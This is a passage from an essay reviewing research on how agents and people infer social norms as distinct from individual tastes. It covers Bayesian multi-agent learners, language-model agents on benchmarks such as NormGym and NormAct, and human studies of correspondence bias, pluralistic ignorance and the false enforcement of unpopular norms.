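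Sanctions would not correct this mistake, because if agents never have occasion to break a rule, no one sees whether others would object. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) treats how to detect prohibitions without enforcement as a separate research question. The newcomer is also unlikely to find out by accident, because it avoids the forbidden act, like the child who never eats the other group's berries.

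### Rules that overlap

Many of the false rules followed logically from real ones. A cleaner that works whenever the river is more than 30% dirty also obeys the six candidate rules that set the threshold between 35% and 60%. The ban on taking apples from other agents' territory implies eight weaker candidates, which forbid it only when few other apples grow nearby. The newcomer often accepted several such rules at once.

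The cause is the mean-field approximation. Suppose there are two candidate rules for cleaners. Rule A requires them to clean when the river is more than 30% dirty, and Rule B when it is more than 40% dirty. Each rule has a prior probability of 5%. When the river is 45% dirty, a cleaner cleans it with probability 0.8 if either rule holds and 0.1 if neither does. The newcomer sees a cleaner do this three times.

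An exact learner considers all four possibilities: neither rule, only A, only B, or both. It assigns a probability of 98% to at least one rule holding, about 50% to each rule, and only 3% to both. One rule is enough to explain the cleaning, so the cleaning is not evidence for a second. The mean-field learner compares each rule separately with having no rule. It counts the same three acts of cleaning in full for both rules, which multiplies the odds of each by 512. It therefore assigns each rule a probability of 96% and accepts both.

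More evidence doesn't correct the error. Suppose the cleaner next cleans a river that is only 35% dirty, which A requires and B doesn't. The exact learner's belief in A rises to 89% and its belief in B falls to 15%, because A explains all the cleaning that B could explain. This is the same explaining away that reduced the canteen visitor's belief in the first diner's taste. The mean-field approximation prevents it between norms. The mean-field learner's belief in A rises further, but its belief in B stays at 96%, because cleaning at 35% is just as likely under B as under no rule.

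Redundant rules do little harm, since an agent that already obeys A loses nothing by also obeying B. The precision of 0.32 therefore makes the newcomer look worse than its behaviour was, and it would not have lost points for such rules on the behavioural score that Cranefield and colleagues used. Redundancy probably does not explain all the false rules, however. If it did, their number should have risen with the number of real norms, but it stayed at about nine to twelve whether one norm was in force or five.

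### Passing norms on

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also studied how communities survive the loss of members who know the rules. They simulated six agents, with an older and a younger one in each role. Three knew the norms at the start. When an agent died, a new one took over its role and started with only a 5% belief in each candidate norm.

The prohibition that protected thinly stocked orchards survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. It applied to everyone, so each new agent had five others to learn from. But the community forgot every obligation it had started with, even when agents lived for 600 steps, twice as long as the newcomer in the main experiment had needed to learn most norms.

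One reason is that obligations apply to particular roles. A young cleaner can learn a cleaner's duties only from the one older cleaner, so it sees fewer examples. The other likely reason is that the agents in this experiment handled uncertainty by drawing a new set of norms every 10 steps. If a cleaner is 80% sure of its duty and must draw that duty three times in a row to finish the job, it has only a 51% chance of finishing. When it fails to draw the duty, it goes back to eating apples. Other agents see that it isn't cleaning, so they become less confident that the duty exists and less likely to follow it themselves.

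The forgetting therefore results partly from how the researchers programmed the agents, and doesn't show that obligations are generally more fragile than prohibitions. An agent that finished any duty it had started would give others a clearer example to learn from.

### Norms without a function

In their last experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan started with three learners, one in each role, and no experienced agents, and shared norms still emerged. Each agent starts with a 5% belief in each of 68 candidate rules, so its first draw contains 3.4 rules on average. It tries these out for 15 steps. The others see it complying and become a little more confident in those rules, which makes them more likely to draw the same ones. Their compliance then raises everyone's belief further.

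The researchers tracked both the arithmetic and the geometric mean of the agents' beliefs. The geometric mean is low if even one agent disbelieves a rule, so its sharp late rise shows that the agents came to agree. But the researchers plotted only the five leading norms that ended with a belief of at least 95%, so the curves show how agreement developed when it did, but not how often it failed to develop.

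Many of the norms that emerged were useless. In eight of the 13 runs, the agents adopted the rule against moving when the river is more than 55% dirty. In six, they came to believe that nobody should move while facing east. A useful norm, that egalitarians should clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty, also emerged in eight runs. The paper prints these frequencies as percentages below 1%, but with 13 runs they only make sense as proportions.

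Useless rules can last because the agents care about norms for their own sake. An agent loses 1 unit, the value of an apple, when it breaks a rule it fully believes in, so it will often obey even a pointless rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan expect agents to settle on more useful norms if they choose more strategically which ones to follow. They also mention research suggesting that rules without a function can help keep a community's other norms stable.

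### Attempts to repair the learner

Cranefield and Dhiman's earlier method already avoids much of the trouble with overlapping rules. It evaluates whole sets of norms and gives longer sets a lower prior. A redundant rule makes a set longer without explaining anything more, so the shorter set comes out as more probable. But their sets contain at most two norms, and sampling was difficult even with those. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest working out beliefs about single norms first, then combining them into beliefs about sets.

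*Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (Li, Petruchik and colleagues, 2024) adapts this kind of learning to medical protocols, where a useless rule could harm patients. As well as watching others, the agents check candidate rules by practising them in a simulated healthcare environment. They also update their beliefs more smoothly, so that a few misleading observations can't cause a sudden jump. The agents learned two real clinical protocols from a set that also contained 30 control norms, and never became confident in an invalid norm.

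Practice is a promising answer to accidentally fulfilled prohibitions, because it tests rules in situations that observation alone may never supply. It works best when following a good rule produces good results, as following a clinical protocol should. It would not reveal an arbitrary convention, such as those Li and colleagues built into NormGym, since a zigzag queue serves people no better than a straight one. Li, Petruchik and colleagues also had only about half as many false candidates to rule out as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan.

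Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, deal with the missing half of the joint model by inferring tastes as well as shared constraints. Their agents cross a small grid with patches of grass, rock and water. Some prefer to walk on grass and others on rock, and none may enter the water. The learner sees 20 paths, ten from each type, in random order and without labels. It gives a permitted path the probability

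P(path) = Σ π_k·exp(R_k(path)) / Z_k

where π_k is the share of agents of type *k*, R_k(path) is what the path is worth to that type, and Z_k adds up exp(R_k) over every path that avoids the forbidden cells.

The learner repeats three steps. It estimates which type of agent probably took each path, adjusts each type's tastes to fit the paths assigned to it, and forbids unvisited cells one at a time, as Scobee and Sastry's method does. Having two types of agent helps, as different tasks did for the kitchen robot, because the rock-lovers' paths show that rock is allowed. Neither type enters the water, so the learner correctly marks it as forbidden.

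The learner also infers that some ordinary cells are forbidden when neither type had a reason to visit them. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the small number of paths, and it is the same error as the accidentally fulfilled prohibition by the river. Learning individual tastes does not prevent this error, because an agent's tastes may explain why it walked through the grass but not fully explain why it missed one particular corner. Similarly, if both types had disliked water, the learner would have had little reason to doubt that water was forbidden.

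The method also treats every constraint as absolute and doesn't model obligations, so it can't handle the farmer who tries to pay and fails. To do so, a learner would have to jointly estimate whether a duty exists and how hard it is to fulfil. A missed payment could then count as evidence that paying was difficult rather than that nothing was owed.

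## Language-model agents in communities with hidden rules

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer had a list of 68 candidate rules and knew what the other agents wanted. A language-model agent, which uses a language model to pick each action from a description of the scene, starts without that list or that knowledge. But the model's training text includes a great deal about human manners, so it is hard to test whether the agent can infer a norm. If such an agent returned its tray in the canteen, it might have inferred the rule from the other diners or already learned in training that people often return trays.

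Researchers can separate inference from recall by inventing rules that no model could have read about. Li and colleagues made NormGym's 50 rules arbitrary for this reason. A model could not know from its training that everyone in a particular café leaves by the left door, so it has to learn this from the other agents.

### A newcomer in a café

In NormGym, the newcomer joins five to nine other agents on a small grid laid out as a café. It has an errand, such as reaching the counter or a seat and then leaving. Shirt colour divides the agents into three groups, and some of the rules depend on these groups.

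| Family of rules | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Everyone must leave through the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue must zigzag away from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | Each shirt colour has its own exit |

The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule. At each step it sees where every agent is, with a red cross on any agent that has just broken the rule. It then moves or waits, and writes down its best guess at the rule and how confident it is. One of the other agents ignores the rule, so the newcomer has violations to observe.

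The researchers then freeze the newcomer's last guess and test it on new errands under the same rule, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar place such as a library. They arrange each errand so that the shortest route breaks the rule. The main score is joint success, the share of tests in which the agent finishes its errand without breaking the rule.

| Who was tested | Joint success, same café | Joint success, new place | Errands completed, same café |
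|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Four smaller open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% | 3.0–49.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each rule | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

The three strongest models could run the errands, and GPT-5.6 Sol usually followed the rule once the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was finding the rule. It scored 69.4% with access rules but only 20.8% with queues. Claude Opus 5 handled queues well but managed only 30.3% with allocation rules. Each rule had only three tests per setting, so Claude's overall lead of 11 points over GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain.

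The human figure uses the best result for each rule, not the average, because Li and colleagues only wanted to check that people could solve the tasks. Fifty people each tried two rules from a random selection of 25, so each rule got about four attempts. If each attempt either succeeded or failed, people who succeeded 41% of the time would produce a best-of-four score of about 88%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a typical person would beat Claude Opus 5.

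Li and colleagues also trained conventional reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error from rewards and penalties, for a million steps on each rule. The better of the two designs reached a joint success of only 12.7%. These agents waited on more than half their steps, perhaps because standing still was the easiest way to avoid a penalty.

### Learning from other agents' mistakes

After every step, Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to score how close each agent's stated belief was to the true rule. An agent's beliefs improved most after its own violations, less after it saw another agent's violation, and hardly at all after it saw others comply.

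Some of this difference is reasonable, because a sanction usually reveals more than a single compliant move, as it did for the travellers on a network. But a red cross on another agent is as informative about a shared rule as a cross on the newcomer. Leibo and colleagues argue that sanctions matter largely because they show onlookers what is appropriate. An agent that ignores sanctions on others has to break a rule itself before it can learn it.

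Small pieces of evidence should also accumulate until they change an agent's belief, but in one of the published cases they did not. GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. Between steps 40 and 96, the other agents made 173 moves that broke this imagined rule without being sanctioned. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its belief throughout and revised it only when one of its own moves drew a penalty.

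A Bayesian learner would have given up the belief much sooner. In NormGym every violation draws a sanction, so a learner who knew this could reject the rule after one unpunished move. If the learner is 99% sure of the rule but thinks that only one violation in twenty draws a sanction, an unpunished violation is 0.95 times as likely if the rule exists as if it doesn't. One such move barely changes the odds, but 173 of them divide the odds by about 7,100 (0.95⁻¹⁷³), and the learner's belief falls to 1.4%. If the learner expects sanctions for half of all violations, its belief falls below 9% after ten such moves.

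This calculation uses only the missing sanctions. The agents' moves are further evidence against such a rule, since agents who followed it would have kept their distance most of the time.

The test's design may partly explain why the agents neglect sanctions on other agents. In Li and colleagues' published prompts, an agent's memory holds the last ten steps and up to five earlier steps in which it was sanctioned itself. It keeps no similar record of sanctions on others, which appear only as crosses on the current picture, so an agent that overlooks a cross can't check for it later.

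But limited memory doesn't fully explain the failure with the 173 moves. The agent carries its belief and confidence from one step to the next, so it could have lowered its confidence a little each time without remembering the earlier moves. Most of the human participants reported learning either by watching others or equally from others' experience and their own.

Agents may use other people's behaviour more in familiar settings. Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, put language models into simulated group chats with unstated norms, such as answering bad news with dark humour. Each model took part in 1,000 chats. After first breaking a norm, Claude Opus 4.7 tended to break it in a smaller share of its later actions if it had seen others follow the norm more often before that first breach (rank correlation −0.33). Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a weaker correlation (−0.24), and four other models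 showed no clear relationship.

The correlations are modest and have another possible explanation. If a norm suits a model's usual style, the model will tend to break it later and less often. It will then have seen more examples before its first breach, even if it learned nothing from them. The models did have strong habits of this kind, complying 99% of the time when a group preferred informal forms of address but only 64% when it preferred formal ones.

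Jacniacki and Bilski also measured how often models backed down after a sanction. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 84% of the time and Mistral Medium 3.1 did so 58%. Across models, they backed down after 80% of open rebukes and 61% of mocking imitations. The researchers, who work for the company Humalike, used another language model to judge the chats, so these rates depend on how that model classified sanctions and apologies.

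### Copying habits along with rules

A newcomer who watches other people closely can still mistake their personal habits for rules. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reading the Room* with a community of agents that debate exam questions. The members share their reasoning with a newcomer only if its message follows a hidden rule, such as including a musical note or replacing "therefore" with an invented word. Otherwise they reply "No response", which doesn't reveal what the newcomer did wrong.

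Newcomers with only a memory of earlier debates rarely learned the rule, even when the researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues then gave the newcomer a separate component, also run by a language model, to work out the rule and edit its messages to comply, which helped a great deal. But when the researchers gave individual members harmless habits that nobody enforced, the components copied those too, and the components that followed the rule best tended to copy the most. One component inferred that every message must contain four markers, although only one of them was required.

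A joint model could reject these extra rules in the same way that it avoids mistaking one diner's unusual taste for a shared norm. If one member has a habit and the other takes part freely without it, the habit is probably the first member's preference rather than a community rule.

Wynn and colleagues then limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave members habits such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying these habits left less room for anything else. Performance fell steeply for nearly all combinations of component and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model they used in the components, both correct answers and compliance with the rule fell by more than half. They conclude that the agents were imitating indiscriminately, unlike preschool children, who copy pointless actions less when copying has drawbacks. But sonnets also fill the conversation with irrelevant text,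 which could make the rule harder to find even for an agent that copied none of them.

In a milder test of the same problem, Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra, unenforced habit, such as pausing after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored perfectly on six of the rules and never mistook the habit for the rule. It did worse on the two that forbade a particular door. In one of these, it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the door.

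Every other agent had the habit of pausing, so the newcomer couldn't dismiss it as one member's taste. It could tell that pausing wasn't a rule only by noticing that leaving it out drew no sanction. GPT-5.6 Sol's success is encouraging, but the researchers had picked rules that were already easy for it. An agent could also have scored 100% while copying the pauses, because pausing broke no rule.

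Differences between the two tests could explain why the results of one look so much worse. NormGym marks the agent that broke the rule as soon as it does so, while in the other test a refusal to reply could be a response to anything in a message. Wynn and colleagues' detailed results also come from smaller models, so they don't show that the strongest models would copy habits as freely.

Even strong models invented rules in NormGym. When Li and colleagues split Claude Opus 5's final beliefs into separate rules, 43% were invented and another 29% only repeated its instructions. In one case, the model correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a required exit route and areas to keep out of. It still had the highest joint success, perhaps because many invented restrictions made an agent take a detour at most. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian newcomer also accepted many false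 rules without much harm.

### Training on some rules and testing on others

Li and colleagues tried to teach the missing skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They fine-tuned it on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. The training tasks included picking the rule from a list, choosing a permitted move and judging whether another agent's move broke the rule.

After training, the model was much better at the tasks themselves. For example, its accuracy at judging other agents' moves under unfamiliar rules rose from 53% to 80%. Its performance as a newcomer improved far less. The best version, trained on both moves and judgments, had a joint success rate of 13.7% (about 7 of 51 tests), up from zero before training. Its beliefs still hardly changed when it saw other agents comply or receive sanctions.

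In the judging task, the model saw a history of moves and sanctions and judged one move. A newcomer has to decide for itself which moves matter while running its own errand, and keep revising its belief over 200 steps. Training on single judgments apparently didn't teach the model to do this. A larger model might benefit more, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

### Familiar norms that nobody mentions

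NormGym's instructions tell the newcomer to look for a rule, but someone who asks a robot to fetch a toy from a friend's house probably won't remind it of the rules about entering bedrooms. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow such familiar norms without a reminder. They used 550 simulated scenes in which the model could complete an ordinary task properly or improperly, for instance by crossing a road at the crossing or away from it.

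GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each planned the actions for every scene. Without any reminder, they reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. When the task was to clean a dirty floor with a mop, they often cleaned it but never put the mop back.

Compliance rose to 43.9% when the instructions included a general reminder, such as "follow traffic rules", and to 63.8% when they stated the specific norm. The models could therefore often follow norms that they did not follow without a reminder. This suggests that even NormGym's low scores might overstate how well an agent would do without being told to look for a rule.

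Zhao and colleagues also tested ways to help Gemini 3 Pro comply. Giving it a list of general norms from a large database barely raised its compliance, from 21.6% to 24.5%, while describing the relevant parts of the scene raised it to 67.1%. They infer that the model already has the norms and mainly fails to pick out the details that matter. But some of the descriptions were close to instructions. The one for the private bedroom prompted the model to consider whether it should go in, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much a plain description helps.

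The low compliance also depends partly on what Zhao and colleagues counted as a norm. They treated eating a piece of bread without then washing the bowl as a violation, although many people would leave the bowl until later. They acknowledge that their norms are not universal.

A model can succeed on NormAct by applying what it already knows, without watching anyone for long or learning from sanctions. NormAct therefore measures a different ability from learning a community's rules. A model could do well on it and still fail to learn a zigzag queue, or learn the queue and do poorly on NormAct.

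### What the other agents want

None of these four tests requires an agent to infer the individual rewards of those around it, which are the other half of the joint model. NormGym comes close, because the newcomer doesn't know the other agents' goals. An agent that leaves by the left door may be obeying a rule or may just have an errand on that side. A good learner has to consider both possibilities, but Li and colleagues score only how the newcomer behaves and what it believes about the rule.

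The members' habits in the debating community are more like tastes, since they belong to individuals and nobody enforces them. Wynn and colleagues measured whether the newcomer copied these habits, but not whether it knew which member had each one. To test that, they could move one member to a group with no rule and ask the newcomer to predict what that member would write. A newcomer that had learned both the group's rule and the member's habits would expect the member to drop the required symbol but keep the habits.

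## People who take conformity for conviction

Researchers can check people's beliefs about real groups, though not their judgments about invented characters such as Teal. They find that people often mistake compliance for preference, as the reward-only model does. A joint model that matched human judgments perfectly would make the same mistakes.

### Essays written to order

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, asked American students to work out a writer's true attitude to Fidel Castro, Cuba's communist leader, from a short essay. Most of the students opposed Castro themselves. In the first experiment, 51 of them read an exam answer that either defended or criticised Castro's Cuba. The exam question either allowed a choice of side or assigned one. The students then predicted how the writer would respond to ten statements, which gave a score from 10 (strongly against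 Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

The second experiment replaced the exam answer with the opening speech of a college debate, where people often defend views they don't hold. Sixty of its 97 participants read a speech that clearly took one side.

| What the reader saw | Average score when the writer chose the side | Average score when someone else chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Exam answer for Castro | 59.6 | 44.1 |
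| Exam answer against Castro | 17.4 | 22.9 |
| Debate speech for Castro | 57.7 | 41.3 |
| Debate speech against Castro | 22.9 | 23.7 |

An assignment like this is an obligation the reader already knows about, so the reader only has to allow for it. Readers partly did so in both experiments, where the gap between the two sides was about half as large when someone else had chosen the side. The gap would have disappeared if the assignment had fully explained the essays. Tan and Ong's stories did not test this kind of explaining away.

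Inattention doesn't explain the remaining gap. In the second experiment, readers of an assigned pro-Castro speech rated the writer's freedom at only 2.08 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some participants first had to write an assigned speech themselves, which made no consistent difference to their judgments. Jones and Harris also wondered whether a competent essay suggested that the writer already knew the arguments. In a third experiment, with 121 participants, they used recorded speeches about racial segregation, and listeners heard the experimenter offer the speaker a list of ready-made arguments. Listeners still inferred that the speaker believed what he said.

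Readers disagreed most about the assigned pro-Castro essays in the first experiment, where the standard deviation was about 12 points, compared with 3 or 4 in the other conditions. Some readers apparently took the essay at face value while others ignored it, so the average of 44 may describe few of them.

Psychologists call this tendency the correspondence bias. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated well-known experiments at many sites and found the bias again with 7,197 participants and essays about the death penalty. On a scale from 1 to 15, participants put writers who had been told to support the death penalty at 10.98 and those who had been told to oppose it at 4.45. When participants predicted what the writers would say if they could talk freely, the average scores were 10.17 and 4.96. The reward-only observer showed the same bias when it judged the stranger who moved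 to a canteen without a rule.

It is less clear whether the bias is equally strong everywhere. In the study that *Many Labs 2* repeated, the gap was 7.5 points among 58 American students but only 2.3 among 49 Japanese students. Japanese participants may have made more allowance for the assignment. But Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, uses speculative numbers to show that a similar difference could arise if the two groups differed only in their beliefs about which attitudes are common. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (2024) finds little cultural variation in the *Many Labs 2* data, but also that the data had little power to detect any.

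### How much an assignment should explain

In an influential review, Gilbert and Malone treat the correspondence bias as a mistake. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, reply that this assumes the situation completely determines what people do. If some opponents of Castro would refuse to defend him, an essay that defends him is still weak evidence that its writer doesn't oppose him.

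In their model, the probability that a writer produces the assigned essay is

P(essay) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s + d)))

where s is the pressure from the situation and d is the writer's own leaning towards that side. This is the joint model with a norm that the observer already knows. The pressure s takes the place of βc, and d takes the place of β times the difference in individual reward.

Suppose one student in four supports Castro, with d at 2 for supporters and −2 for opponents. A reader sees a pro-Castro essay.

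| Pressure to defend Castro | Supporters who would write the essay | Opponents who would write it | Probability that the writer is a supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (s = 0) | 88% | 12% | 71% |
| Moderate (s = 2) | 98% | 50% | 40% |
| Strong (s = 4) | 99.8% | 88% | 27% |
| Nobody can refuse | 100% | 100% | 25% |

The last row is the only one in which the essay gives no evidence about whether the writer is a supporter. A reader who is unsure how strong the pressure is should also infer something about the writer. If the reader thinks that moderate pressure and an order nobody can refuse are equally likely, the probability that the writer is a supporter is 31%.

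In practice, people can refuse to write what they are told to. Walker and colleagues cite a 1980 study by Sherman in which fewer than 70% of students complied when told to write in favour of a controversial school policy. They also cite work by Morris and Larrick (1995), whose participants expected about 85% of writers to comply and judged the writers' attitudes in line with that expectation. In the model, a reader should ignore the essay almost entirely only if more than 98% of writers would comply.

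Readers may even have allowed enough for the assignment. Walker and colleagues assume that a neutral writer complies 88% of the time and that attitudes vary widely. Under these assumptions, the assignment should shrink the gap between the two sides by a little under 40%, whereas it shrank by half in Jones and Harris's experiments. But the assumptions are only plausible guesses, and the model predicts a reduced gap at almost any level of pressure short of total. We therefore can't tell from the results whether readers judged the pressure correctly or underestimated it.

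The model explains one finding better than the idea that people generally neglect situations. In experiments by Quattrone (1982), participants who knew that an author already held the opinion in an essay still suspected that outside pressure had influenced it. If people generally neglected situations, they would have overlooked the pressure. In the model, neither the opinion nor the pressure fully explains the essay, so the model attributes the essay partly to each.

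### Consistent judgments that are still wrong

Jennings distinguishes between whether a judgment follows from the reader's assumptions and whether it is right about the writer. In a study with Kaiping Peng, 127 students read an assigned essay, guessed the writer's attitude, and reported their own attitude and how extreme the essay seemed. On a scale from −4 to 4, their guesses averaged 1.16 for one side and −0.56 for the other. A Bayesian model based on their other answers gave 1.21 and −0.50. The fit is close, but the researchers tried several values for the strength of the pressure on the writer and kept the one that worked best.

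Jennings nevertheless thinks such guesses are probably wrong about the writers. In earlier experiments, readers saw essays that other participants had actually written to order, and guessed attitudes closer to the essays' positions than the attitudes the writers reported. The readers had reasoned sensibly, but from a false belief about how people respond to instructions.

People who take conformity for conviction may violate the joint model's assumption that the observer knows how strongly a norm affects behaviour. In the canteen with a tray-return rule, 80% of diners who don't like returning trays do so anyway. A visitor who knows the rule and this figure should raise the probability that a diner likes returning trays from 10% to 12% after seeing one return. If the visitor thinks only 40% of reluctant diners obey, the probability rises to 21%. The visitor can make this mistake despite knowing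 the rule, because they underestimate how strongly it affects behaviour.

Jennings also points out that an assigned essay can be uninformative about the writer's attitude only if whoever assigned it ignored that attitude. A debate coach who gives students the sides they prefer violates this condition, along with the joint model's assumption that norms and tastes are unrelated. That assumption also fails when people choose jobs or clubs whose rules suit them, because their compliance is then some evidence of what they like.

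People can also do more than a rule requires. The joint model's violation term treats every compliant action alike, but in *Many Labs 2* readers inferred more about the writer's attitude when they found the essay more persuasive. They may have been right to, since a reluctant writer has little reason to argue well, though a conscientious writer might argue well for any side.

### Students who think everyone else is comfortable

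Readers of an assigned essay know that the writer was under pressure, but in everyday life people have to guess how much pressure others feel. In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported four studies of alcohol use among Princeton University students. On average, students were less comfortable with campus drinking than they believed the average student to be. If they had judged one another correctly, the two averages would have matched.

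This is a case of pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject or doubt something but believe that the others accept it. In *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, Schroeder and Prentice (1998) write that most students think their peers are uniformly more comfortable with drinking than they are themselves. These students overestimate their peers' average comfort and underestimate how much their peers differ.

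In the joint model, a norm puts the same pressure on everyone, and observers know this. But a student who drinks to fit in may recognise the pressure on themselves and still think other people drink because they enjoy it. Suppose 30% of students are comfortable with heavy drinking. With a norm in force, these students drink at a party with probability 0.95 and the others with probability 0.80, so about 85% of students drink. An observer who thinks nobody else feels any pressure expects comfortable students to drink with probability 0.90 and the others with probability 0.10. To explain why so many students drink, this observer has to conclude that 93% are comfortable with heavy drinking.

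Going to more parties won't correct this conclusion, because a norm and a common taste can produce the same public behaviour. It may even make the observer more confident. But the surveys don't show how students formed their beliefs. Students may have relied on stories about drinking, or noticed the loudest drinkers most. So the evidence that students misjudge one another is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of why they do.

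Mistaken beliefs about other people's tastes can also change a person's own tastes. When Prentice and Miller followed students over a semester, men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly believed to be the norm, while women's did not. The version of the joint model in which norms shape tastes doesn't quite cover this, because these men were adjusting to a level of approval they had mostly imagined.

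### Husbands who misjudge their neighbours

By custom, husbands in Saudi Arabia usually have the final say over whether their wives work. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that the vast majority of the young married men they studied there privately supported women working outside the home. The men substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed with them, even among men from their own social setting, such as neighbours.

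Bursztyn and colleagues then told a random selection of the men how much support there really was. These men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, although signing up was costly. Four months later, their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home. In a separate experiment with a local company, the researchers gave randomly chosen women the same kind of information, which led them to switch from an enumerator's job at home to a better-paid version of the job outside the home.

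Because the selection was random, there is good evidence that the information caused these changes. The cost of signing up also makes it less likely that the men were only trying to please the researchers. Some may have changed their minds about women's work when they heard that other men supported it, so the effect may not come entirely from men feeling free to act on wishes they already had. But most men had supported it beforehand, so fewer could have changed their minds this way.

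These results show that members of a group can be wrong about its norms, contrary to the assumption built into Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents. A newcomer who asked these husbands what other men thought would have heard many answers that were wrong in the same direction, and pooling them would have made the newcomer more confident in the error. Asking each man privately for his own opinion would have worked much better.

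The experiment also shows why the penalty for breaking a norm, c, can't always be treated as fixed. If a norm depends on what people expect of each other, as Bicchieri argues, correcting those expectations weakens the norm without changing their preferences. A joint model with a constant c would miss this, even if it had inferred everyone's preferences correctly.

*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a later survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh. It included two of the same questions and largely found the same underestimation, but the pattern was markedly different for three questions about how women's work affects the family. People may misjudge others' support for women's right to work without making the same error about every related opinion.

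### Enforcers who dislike the rule

In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) tested whether people who rebuke others for breaking a rule necessarily support it. In experiments built around a wine tasting and the evaluation of an academic text, participants who had gone along with a group's opinion under social pressure then publicly criticised a lone dissenter. The researchers argue that people do this to make their conformity look sincere. In a third study, observers took enforcement as a sign of sincere support.

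Suppose only 20% of diners in the canteen privately support its tray-return rule. When someone abandons a tray, supporters rebuke them 30% of the time, and the other diners do so 20% of the time because they want to seem sincere. The probability that a diner who gives a rebuke supports the rule is then 27%. An observer who expects non-supporters to give rebukes only 2% of the time would put it at 79%.

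The observer is wrong about the diner's taste but right that the rule exists, and the rebuke is still good evidence for the rule. With these numbers, 22% of diners would rebuke an offender. If only 2% would do so without a rule, a rebuke is 11 times as likely when the rule exists.

The earlier model of punishment, in which an authority can gain or lose by punishing, could represent this motive as a gain in reputation. But the observer would have to know that the gain was available, and people who enforce a rule for this reason have a strong incentive to hide their motive. Their rebukes also increase the pressure on everyone else and make support for the rule look more common than it is. A group could keep a rule going this way even if nobody in it liked the rule.

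### Evidence from private choices

To find out what people want, a learner needs to see some choices they make in private. Suppose the college in the drinking example lets students sign up privately for a party with or without alcohol. Students who are comfortable with drinking choose alcohol with probability 0.90, and the others with probability 0.10. If 30% of students are comfortable, 34% will choose alcohol, and if 93% are comfortable, about 85% will. Each student who chooses the party without alcohol shifts the odds towards 30% over 93% by a factor of about 4.3, whereas the drinking at public parties fits both percentages equally well.

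The students must believe the choice is private. An anonymous survey hides their answers from friends, but they may still say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Costly choices such as the Saudi husbands' sign-ups are harder to explain as attempts to please the researcher, although other people may later notice the consequences. Even a completely private choice can reflect guilt about breaking a rule.

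The learner needs to see public choices as well as private ones, because private choices reveal little about what the group enforces. A learner that saw only the private sign-ups might correctly conclude that most students would rather not drink, then wrongly predict that most won't drink at the next party. If it saw the same students make both kinds of choice, it could estimate their tastes from what they do in private and the pressure on them from how their behaviour changes in public.
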